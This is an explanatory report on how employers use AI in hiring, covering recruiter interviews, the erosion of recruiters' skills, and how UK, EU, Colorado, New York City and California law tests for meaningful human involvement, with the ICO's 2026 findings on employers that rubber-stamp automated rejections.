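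The Australian recruiters Sheard interviewed had considerable control over their tools and sometimes used it to screen people out. One had tested the best performers in a call centre, built a profile of the "ideal person" from the results, and interviewed only applicants who matched it. The same recruiter described filtering CVs for managers who would only see people with top university grades, and nobody looked at the rest. Sheard points out that grades can stand in for social class, so the person who sets the filter can introduce bias even if the software works perfectly.

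More recent interviews show that employers limit AI to different degrees. Zillow, a property website, uses AI to book and document interviews but not to screen résumés. Pearson, an education company, doesn't use AI for screening either, and its HR chief told Fast Company that other employers had been sued over it. Absorb Software, which makes training software, has AI rank résumés and a person review every one. The reviewer spends a couple of minutes on highly ranked applicants and about 30 seconds on lower-ranked ones. The AI only supports the reviewer's decision, but applicants it wrongly ranks low get the least attention.

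In *When AI should—and shouldn't—handle hiring* (Mills, November 2026), Thomas Ioele, chief executive of the staffing company TalentBridge, said that recruiters should make the final judgements and that AI suits early tasks, including outreach, scheduling and initial screening. By contrast, if AI were limited to low-stakes tasks, people would do the screening. Ioele also said that applicants should know how much weight the AI's assessment carries and whether a person reviews it.

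Ajonbadi, Adekoya and colleagues (2026), in *The Augmented Recruiter*, interviewed 22 people at two large Qatari companies between January and March 2025. One company had a tracking system with AI screening, and the other screened CVs with AI tools including ChatGPT. The study concludes that AI made hiring much more efficient but worked best as an aid to people. It covers only two companies, both of which agreed to take part, and some interviewees worked in accounting, marketing or sales rather than recruitment.

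Some limits on AI reflect the individual recruiter's views. Among the US recruiters, one did not trust AI to screen anyone, another did not want it used in interviews, and a third, with one year's experience, couldn't think of a task that should be off limits. If an employer doesn't set a rule, its limit on AI may depend on which recruiter handles the vacancy.

### Why recruiters use AI and what they gain

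Many of the 22 recruiters did not feel they had freely chosen to use AI. One said using AI would be a corporate goal the following year, with every department looking for ways to use it more. Another said "the company is asking us to use it". Some worried about falling behind colleagues who filled jobs faster, or about their company losing to competitors.

Recruiters also wanted help handling the number of applications. They said that AI lets people apply for jobs without considering whether they're eligible, and one had seen salespeople apply for editing jobs. Employers respond by filtering more, which gives applicants another reason to use AI to get past the filters. Pearson's HR chief described the same problem to Fast Company.

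Recruiters disagreed about how much time AI saves. One said it saved 60% of the day, and another said it helped "massively". But a junior recruiter sometimes spent so long writing instructions for ChatGPT that she could have done the task herself, and a more experienced one still ran manual searches to find the best candidates. An agency recruiter said that AI helped "a little bit" day to day, but that she knew of no company whose placements had jumped because of it. Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains were marginal overall, which is a reasonable reading of mixed answers, though nobody measured the time saved.

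Companies' own figures also vary by task. Zillow says AI cut the time to schedule an interview from 19 hours to 30 minutes, though most of the 19 hours was probably spent waiting for replies. Using AI to document interviews saved its team 33 hours a quarter, or about two and a half hours a week. Cognizant, an IT services company, says AI can make 300 calls an hour to check applicants' availability and interest, while a recruiter makes four or five.

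Time saved on one task may not make hiring faster or cheaper overall. SHRM's *Recruitment Is Broken* reports that the average cost and time per hire both rose over the three years to 2025, as generative AI spread. This doesn't show that AI caused the increases, since both might have risen even more without it.

The US interviews contain little evidence that employers were hiring better people. The agency recruiter said that applicants who looked right on paper sometimes couldn't do the job, and that this was causing high turnover. She had also seen recruiters use AI to improve the résumés of candidates who then disappointed at the interview. Agency incentives may contribute to this, because a recruiter who needs to fill jobs quickly can benefit from sending a candidate whom the employer later regrets meeting. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for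 Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that recruiters, agencies, companies and job seekers have different needs.

### Loss of skill and gut feeling

Human oversight depends on recruiters who can judge an applicant without the AI. Some of the 22 interviewees were already reluctant to do this. A chief executive who used ChatGPT said of reading résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that." The agency recruiter had AI write technical screening questions and admitted she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would know much more if someone had trained her in the technology. The recruiter with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to be unable to do her job without it.

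Junior recruiters seemed most at risk from relying on AI. Experienced staff may forget some of what they know, but a beginner who has always used AI summaries may never learn to take notes or spot a promising career in a messy CV. An employer might not notice this gap for years because its experienced recruiters would still be catching mistakes.

AI also taught some recruiters new skills. One learned to write Excel formulas from ChatGPT's explanations and can now write some without its help. The agency recruiter used it to understand technical jobs well enough to talk to applicants. The evidence of lost skill is self-reported, from a single interview, and no one tested the recruiters' ability before and after they began using AI. It is enough to justify precautions, but not to estimate how much skill they have lost.

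Surati and colleagues suggest that employers add some deliberate friction. A recruiter could write down their own reasons for favouring an applicant before seeing the AI's output. This would give them practice and leave a record of what they thought without it. It would also use some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Recruiters who no longer trust applications are also relying more on instinct. Several had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job too well. One treated bold text as a "yellow flag" that AI might have written the application. Others spoke of "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", or said they were valuable because they could judge who would fit a company's culture and AI could not. An applicant who used AI only to correct their English could easily be rejected because of these suspicions.

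Judgements about cultural fit are a well-known source of bias in hiring, and one recruiter said there was "so much room for bias" in hers. AI can sometimes counteract this. The chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman and she did well on a take-home test. The test result supported ChatGPT's recommendation, but a recruiter who rejects someone because a résumé feels too polished usually has nothing comparable to check that judgement against.

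## What the law counts as human involvement

A recruiter who clicks "reject" beside every low score often hasn't made a decision in the legal sense. Under data protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union (EU), and under California's privacy rules, an employer avoids the special duties for automated decisions only if a person took a real part in deciding. Colorado's new law applies based on whether the AI's output influenced the result, so an employer whose recruiters consider every applicant can still have many duties there, even if it has few in the United Kingdom. New York City's law applies based on how much weight the employer gave the output.

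### United Kingdom: real review or safeguards

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which took effect in February 2026, give employers much more freedom to automate decisions. They replaced a rule inherited from the EU, under which an employer could leave a significant decision to a machine only if a contract made this necessary, a law authorised it or the applicant explicitly consented.

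Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The articles don't define "meaningful", but the ICO looks for a reviewer with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome before it applies. Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data, for example to predict their performance at work. A fit score is profiling, so the more closely a recruiter's decisions follow the scores, the harder it is to show that the recruiter was meaningfully involved.

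An employer with meaningful human involvement in every decision is not subject to the special rules, though it must still handle data fairly, tell applicants how it uses their data and have a lawful reason for using it. Otherwise, the employer must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. It has to give applicants information about the automated decision and let them respond to it, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Under automation with oversight, the retailer in the earlier example has its AI reject 660 of the people it scores. The law allows this, but the retailer must provide the safeguards to all 660. Having a person review a rejection after a complaint is a safeguard, but it does not make the original rejection a human decision.

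Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. An employer can't normally base a solely automated decision on such data without explicit consent, and consent is hard to rely on in hiring because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. Applicants often include this information in their CVs without being asked. They may mention volunteering for a church or explain a gap in employment by describing an illness, and a tool that scores the whole CV may use such details.

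The UK rules suit an employer that reviews applications properly or one that openly automates its decisions and handles challenges to them well. An employer faces the most legal risk if it calls its process decision support while its recruiters approve whatever the tool suggests. It is making automated decisions but has probably not set up the safeguards, because it believes it doesn't need them.

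The details may still change. The ICO has been rewriting its guidance on automated decisions to fit the new articles. It is also due to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which courts would have to take into account. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

### European Union: scores that others rely on

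The EU still has the older rule, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

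Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The same guidelines give employers some leeway in large recruitment drives, because a company that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may need an automated sift to remove irrelevant ones before it can enter a contract with anyone. The retailer has a much weaker case for this, since a few recruiters could read its 700 applications in a week.

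In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That change would help an employer like the retailer.

A score can fall under Article 22 even when a recruiter makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused someone credit after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

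The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

A company that sells fit scores is in a similar position if its customers nearly always follow them, and might itself be making automated decisions about applicants. But the ruling concerned credit, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A recruiter who reads applications and often departs from the ranking relies on the score far less than those lenders did. It is unclear how often a recruiter can agree with a score before they are drawing strongly on it. An employer that records overrides will have better evidence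 of how its recruiters use scores than one that has only a written policy.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account. Article 22A focuses on the person who takes the decision, while the ruling focuses on the score that person receives.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI intended for recruitment or selection as high-risk, in particular AI used to target job adverts, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

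Human review does not make a hiring tool low-risk. A system that scores applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, just like one that rejects them itself. What can take a tool out of the category is a limit on its task. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, if it does one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data or spotting duplicate documents;
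- an improvement to work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a draft;
- a check for unusual patterns in past human decisions, if it doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, translating or transcribing files.

These exemptions fit a low-stakes limit and administrative-only use well. The retailer could use AI to put 700 CVs into one layout or transcribe an interview. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow or preparatory. Ranking the CVs only to set the reading order would probably not be exempt, because the tool has to evaluate each applicant. Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that shortens an answer may not profile the applicant, but one that lists their strengths and weaknesses almost certainly does.

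The Act is also stricter about sourcing than many employers would expect. Its high-risk list includes targeted job adverts, presumably because people can't apply for a vacancy they never see.

For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (usually the company that developed it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system to make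 or help make decisions about them.

None of this requires a person to decide on each applicant. A supervisor who watches pass rates and can halt the tool may satisfy the AI Act, while the tool's rejections still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR. An employer that uses automation with oversight in the EU must comply with both.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, even with human oversight, unless they are used for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

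### Colorado: a score that the employer has seen

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about a job. Output meets that test only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or narrowing the choice.

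The law mostly doesn't cover AI used only for administration. It excludes routine scheduling, communicating decisions and other low-stakes processes that don't materially influence who is selected. It also excludes AI that summarises or organises information for a person to review, as long as the AI doesn't produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. Advertising and search are excluded too, so an employer could argue that AI searches of a CV database are exempt. The EU's list would probably cover those searches if the tool assessed the people it found.

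With decision support, it can be hard to tell whether a score influenced a recruiter, so the attorney general's rules use a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the text adopted on 19 November. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process".

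The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. It can show, for example, that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, had enough time and authority to do so, and knew the subject. The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

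An employer might try to avoid the presumption by hiding scores until the recruiter has decided. This could work if nobody at the company looks at the scores earlier, since the rule refers to review by the employer, not just the recruiter. Letting the AI reject people without anyone seeing their scores would not help, because its output alone would then determine the outcome.

Overrides are imperfect evidence of human involvement. They show that a recruiter felt free to disagree with the tool, but a recruiter using an accurate tool may have little reason to disagree. If employers start treating overrides as proof of compliance, some recruiters may reject good recommendations just to create a record. Notes written before the recruiter sees the tool's score would be better evidence of independent judgement.

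Before the attorney general adopted the presumption, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower one. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf that parts of the October draft went beyond the law. The rules do shift the burden of proof to employers, but the legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions to clarify "materially influence", which weakens the Chamber's objection.

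Summaries of the earlier drafts are now unreliable. Colorado's attorney general filed the first draft on 11 August 2026, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The standard for "materially influence" was still undecided then, and the office asked the public for views on it, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported.

### Notices, deadlines and human review in Colorado

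If the law covers the retailer's tool, the retailer must tell applicants before using it, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to get more information, correct wrong data, or ask for a human review. Staney reports that the rules give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information. The employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist with it.

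Suppose the retailer rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027 and sends the explanation on the last permitted day, 3 February. If the applicant asks for a review that day, the retailer has until 20 March to finish it. That is 75 days after the rejection, and the retailer has probably filled the job by then. The law gives the applicant a chance to be reconsidered, but it doesn't require the employer to keep the vacancy open.

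The Colorado General Assembly's text defines "meaningful human review" in detail. The reviewer needs training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the AI's output. They also need to know the tool's purpose, its main limitations, the types of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output. A recruiter who sees only a score could not meet this standard. However, employers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so applicants for mass-hiring jobs may get less than the definition describes.

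In the UK, the duty to provide safeguards does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved before the decision. Colorado's safeguard is meaningful human review after a rejection. A careful review beforehand helps the employer only if the employer can prove that the review was independent of the score.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The office must give an employer 60 days to fix a violation it considers fixable, unless the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post, so early enforcement would probably have been light in any case.

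For now, Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the state's new AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the previous law, and the attorney general agreed to a temporary hold. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including the new one. xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of the rules to request the injunction. If final adoption was on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December 2026, but Staney described the rules on 3 December as adopted and not yet final.

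Under the hold, the attorney general can't punish violations that occur before the cut-off date, even after that date passes, at least while the order stands. Applicants can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

### New York City: how much the score weighs

New York City's Local Law 144 applies when a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection counts a tool as doing so if the employer relies on its score, tag or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. The employer must then commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

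For example, suppose the retailer decides whom to interview by weighting a work sample at 40%, references at 30% and the AI's fit score at 30%. The law probably doesn't cover the tool, because the fit score doesn't have the most weight. If the fit score instead counted for 40% and the work sample for 30%, the retailer would need an audit.

The test depends on how much weight the score gets compared with other factors, regardless of the reviewer's training, time or authority. This makes the rule easy to apply, but employers can also easily avoid it by setting the right weights on paper, even if their recruiters are rushed. The law still covers a careful recruiter who gives the score slightly more weight than any other factor. The real weights may also differ from the written ones, since a recruiter who sees a low score first may mark the work sample more harshly.

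### California: two sets of rules

California's privacy rules are close to the UK's approach. From 1 January 2027, they apply to automated technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside everything else relevant to the decision, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

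If an employer meets all three conditions, these rules do not apply to the tool. The employment law firm Littler points out that meeting them may not be practical when AI ranks thousands of online applicants for a few positions. Unlike the ICO, California does not mention time in its conditions, but someone probably could not analyse thousands of applications without enough of it.

If the rules apply, the employer must tell applicants in advance how the tool works and what part a person plays. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, there is an exception for hiring: an employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well someone could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception gives employers a reason to test whether the tool's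 scores predict job performance, which they would not learn by adding a human reviewer.

The privacy rules may not cover smaller companies. The rules apply only to a business that has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or gets over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

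California's civil rights rules, by contrast, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to any computational process that makes decisions or "facilitates" human ones, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. They therefore cover decision support, however carefully the recruiter works. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Ward's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* (2025). An employer can use anti-bias testing in its defence, and DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) notes that the quality, scope and recency of the testing matter, as does the employer's response to the results. The rules also treat a company authorised to recruit or screen applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent.

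### Mobley v. Workday and federal opposition to state laws

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, also centers on whether a supplier can be an employer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He received one rejection at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

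In July 2024, the court allowed the main discrimination claims to continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. It reasoned that, on Mobley's account, employers had delegated to the software a job their own staff used to do, and that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying criteria that employers had set. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they suggest that an employer and its supplier may both face claims over the same rejection, and that a supplier can't avoid a lawsuit just by describing its product as a tool.

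Federal discrimination law has no separate test for human involvement. If a hiring process unlawfully excludes older applicants, it doesn't matter whether a recruiter or an algorithm sent the rejections. Reviewers can help an employer by catching unfair results, but having them is not a defence.

The federal government is meanwhile trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them. An executive order can't override a state law on its own; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, its first attempt to overturn a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

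Colorado then replaced the disputed law with one that relies on notices, explanations and reviews, and leaves discrimination to existing statutes. The new law may be harder to attack on the same grounds, but xAI can amend its complaint. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration made another proposal against state AI laws in July, which singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" even though the state had already repealed it. Employers have to prepare for January without knowing whether the new law will survive.

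### One ranked list under each test

If the retailer's AI ranks 700 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20, the legal result depends heavily on what the recruiter does between seeing the list and sending the invitations. In the table, one recruiter invites the first 20 names without opening any applications. The other sees the ranking but reads all 700 applications, has the authority and time to choose anyone, and chooses the same 20 people.

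| Legal test | Recruiter invites the top 20 unread | Recruiter reads all 700 and agrees with the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Solely automated; safeguards for the 680 rejected | Meaningful human involvement, so no special safeguards |
| EU GDPR | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably allowed, unless the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk |
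| Colorado | Covered, and the employer cannot rebut the presumption | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this with evidence |
| New York City | Audit and notice | Audit and notice only if the ranking outweighs every other factor or overrules them |
| California privacy rules | Covered, but the hiring exception may remove the opt-out and appeal | Not covered |
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered |

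Most recruiters will do something in between. Suppose one reads the top 40 of 700 applications closely and picks 20. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 40 people, but the other 660 were rejected because of the ranking alone. The ICO would probably treat those rejections as automated, and a Colorado employer would struggle to show an independent review of applications that nobody opened. Under New York's rules, the ranking was the only factor in those rejections.

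The recruiter who reads every application may also have trouble proving it. All 20 choices match the AI's, so the employer has no overrides to show as evidence. If the recruiter finished in a single day, the employer would also struggle to argue that the recruiter had enough time. Notes on why particular applicants succeeded or failed would help.

An employer that hires in several places could follow the strictest applicable rule at each step, but that rule would differ from step to step. Reading every application takes the retailer outside California's privacy rules but doesn't change its duties under the AI Act. A bias audit satisfies New York's rule and helps defend against a discrimination claim in California, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant in London a person to appeal to. If the retailer removed the ranking and used AI only to reformat CVs, nearly every rule in the table would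 stop applying, apart from ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

### If the employer built the model

Building the ranking model in-house changes the retailer's duties most in the EU. Under the AI Act, a company that develops a system and uses it itself is both the provider and the user. From December 2027, the retailer would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, and assess whether it complies with the Act before using it. If the retailer bought the same model instead, the supplier would have most of these duties.

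Under the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk also counts as a provider, even if they trained nothing. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may therefore be a provider, even though it thinks of itself as a customer.

Colorado is more lenient. It exempts a company from the duties of a developer if the company builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions. The retailer would still owe applicants notices, explanations and reviews. A recruitment agency that let its clients use its model to choose candidates would probably lose the exemption.

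Who owns the model also affects who is liable. In a Colorado discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the employer, and a contract generally can't make one cover the other's share. An employer that built its own model has no supplier to share the fault with, but it has access to the factors behind each score. A reviewer needs those factors under Colorado's definition, and a supplier may withhold them as a trade secret.

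The GDPR tests in the UK and the EU don't change when a retailer writes its own hiring software, because an employer is responsible for its hiring decisions whoever wrote the software. The gap in legal protection that worried the court in the SCHUFA case mostly disappears, since the same company calculates the score and rejects the applicant, and can explain both. If the retailer trains its model on past applicants' data, it needs a lawful basis for that use too.

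New York City's audit requirement covers tools that employers build themselves as well as those they buy. The auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the tool, or who works for the employer, so the retailer's own data scientists could test the model for bias but could not serve as its auditors.

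## What regulators and outside testers found

Employers' accounts don't make clear what happens to applicants whom a tool scores badly. The ICO examined this with 37 British employers and concluded that 16 were probably letting software make decisions about applicants. Most of the 37 thought their tools only supported a person's decision. Outside testers have examined the tools, and researchers in New York City have searched for the bias audits that the law there requires.

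### How the ICO examined employers

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Introduction*, staff looked for employers by searching the web, reading customer case studies on the websites of more than ten suppliers, and checking privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automation. They picked employers from a range of sectors that used different suppliers and automated different stages of hiring. Of the 37 employers, the ICO met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some demonstrated their tools from both the applicant's and the employer's side. Employers also sent privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how they used personal data.

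The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted (43%) were likely to be making solely automated decisions. It had sought out employers that automate, so this figure isn't an estimate for British employers in general. The share must be higher among employers that were still using the tools, since some of the 37 had already stopped.

Employers took part in the ICO's work voluntarily, and it was not an audit or a formal investigation. The ICO did not track what happened to applicants or fully explore how accurate the tools were. Its findings are good evidence that employers misdescribe their own processes, but we can't tell from them how many suitable people the tools turned away.

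The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That is close to the ICO's 43%, but the samples are too different for the similarity to mean much.

Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring times, brought them candidates who did better in the final stages, and improved retention. The ICO reported these benefits without testing them. The employers that had stopped using automated recruitment said they no longer had a business need for it. They may simply have had fewer vacancies to fill.

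### Red, amber and green applicants

The ICO describes a manager who can see each applicant's colour and their answers to the tool's questions, but who starts with the green applicants and only glances at the red ones. This shows how an employer can have a person handle every application and still automate decisions.

The manager reads the answers of applicants the tool rated green and decides who goes forward. These are human decisions, because the manager weighs the evidence and could reject someone the tool rated green. Some amber applicants may get the same attention. The manager does not read the red applicants' answers, despite being able to read them and advance any of those applicants, so the ICO calls those rejections rubber-stamping.

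Suppose the retailer's tool rates 160 of its 700 applicants green, 140 amber and 400 red. The manager spends three minutes on each green applicant and on half of the amber ones, and five seconds on each red one. The work takes about 12 hours. The software records a human click for all 700 applicants, but only 230 have had a proper review. If the manager rejects the 70 unread amber applicants along with the 400 red ones, the retailer owes the legal safeguards to 470 people.

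The manager has good reason to work this way, because the task is to find ten people to hire and an hour spent on green applicants will probably produce more interviews than an hour spent on red ones. When reading the green applicants' answers, the manager can catch a weak applicant whom the tool rated too highly, but nobody catches a strong applicant whom it wrongly rated red. Human review can therefore improve the retailer's shortlist without helping the people the tool wrongly rejects.

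The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter whose tool analyses answers to interview questions and ranks the applicants. The recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers, along with other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person advances. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. The software could be identical in both cases, but the second recruiter considers every applicant, including those ranked lowest, and has information besides the score.

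Reviewing the retailer's 700 applications this way, at three minutes each, would take 35 hours, nearly three times as long as the colour-coded version. The ICO acknowledges that this conflicts with employers' aim of reducing human work when they buy these tools. It allows an employer to skip this review if the employer accepts that it is automating decisions and provides the safeguards.

### Rules that people set in advance

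The ICO does not count the result of a knockout question as a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. An automatically marked test is different, even if its questions have right and wrong answers. In an example from the ICO's older draft guidance, an IT company gives applicants a multiple-choice aptitude test, and software marks and ranks them. The ICO approves if the company treats the result as one factor and also puts every candidate through a group exercise and an interview that people score. If the company uses the test alone to remove half of the candidates, it is making solely automated decisions. (The ICO wrote this before the law changed, when the company would also have needed a legal exception. It could now do the same thing with safeguards.)

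The ICO also does not count designing the scoring as reviewing a case. A psychologist who gives adaptability a weight of 20% has made a judgement about the job, but has not considered whether the tool misread one applicant's unusual answer. By the same reasoning, a monthly check of pass rates is useful supervision but does not make last month's rejections human decisions.

### Bias checks and risk assessments

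Many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, according to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*. Many did ask suppliers about bias testing before buying, run trials, or monitor results through dashboards and monthly reviews. Most tools also had an optional question about demographic characteristics, and employers used the answers to look for bias rather than to choose applicants. This monitoring can miss bias if people who skip the question fare differently from those who answer it.

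One employer used a chat-based assessment that rated applicants red, amber or green. A red rating did not formally rule anyone out, but the employer did not periodically check the tool's results and had never tracked how often applicants with a red rating got a job.

That count would have been an easy way to learn whether the ratings were really advisory. But if no applicant rated red is ever hired, the tool may be very accurate, or managers may never look at those applicants. The employer could find out which by interviewing a random sample of them.

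The ICO saw no evidence of hiring managers using unapproved tools. But it got its information from employers, who may not know if a manager pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account. The ICO also found that employers usually offered an alternative, often a phone interview, to disabled applicants who could not use the automated method.

UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In it, the organisation must describe what it plans to do, identify the risks and say how it will reduce them. The ICO's *DPIAs* reports that several employers had not realised they needed a DPIA. Others had badly outdated assessments, or had signed off assessments with the risk section empty.

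One employer used psychometric grades to decide automatically whom to interview. A single member of its legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the assessment, which consisted largely of yes-or-no answers and identified no risks. Another employer used a chatbot to conduct and score first interviews. In its own assessment, it answered that it was "unsure" whether this was automated decision-making and rated the overall remaining risk "very high". The law required it to reduce that risk or consult the ICO, but it went ahead without doing either.

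### What employers told applicants

Applicants could usually tell they were dealing with an automated tool, since they had to play its games or answer its questions, but they were much less likely to learn what it decided. One employer's privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated". Others sent applicants to the supplier's privacy notice, which can't explain how a particular employer uses the scores. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports little evidence that employers explained the logic of their tools, and none that they told applicants about the tools' accuracy.

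The same chapter describes two employers that fell short on human review. One scored applicants on games and had an online form for requesting human review, but never directed applicants to the privacy notice that contained the link. The other, which used the interviewing chatbot, told applicants in its emails that they had a right to human review, but had no procedure for handling requests.

Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely questioned a decision. The ICO says it can't tell why from its evidence. Some applicants may have accepted the result, but those who didn't know that software had rejected them had little reason to ask for a person to review the decision. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't prove that an employer's tool works.

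### Safeguards for open automation

An employer that chooses to automate hiring decisions should explain to applicants, when it collects their data, how it uses the tool to make decisions, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist. After a decision, it must give the applicant information about that particular decision, in addition to the general privacy notice. The applicant must then be able to respond, contest the result and have a person review it. The ICO accepts that employers can withhold details that would let candidates game the system.

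An applicant also gains very little by winning a challenge after the retailer has filled all ten jobs, so the retailer would need to hear challenges before the live interviews or keep some places open. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) adds that employers should test regularly for bias, ask suppliers about their own tests and consider monthly reviews.

The ICO's older guidance gives an example of how a challenge could work. A financial company receives 20,000 applications for its graduate scheme. It uses software to remove people who do not meet the minimum criteria, and the software is 99.9% accurate. The ICO calculates that it will probably remove 20 suitable candidates. The company considers this error rate acceptable as long as it has safeguards and candidates can challenge the result. It tells applicants that the software removes only people who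 do not meet the criteria, so a rejected applicant who does meet them will know that something has gone wrong.

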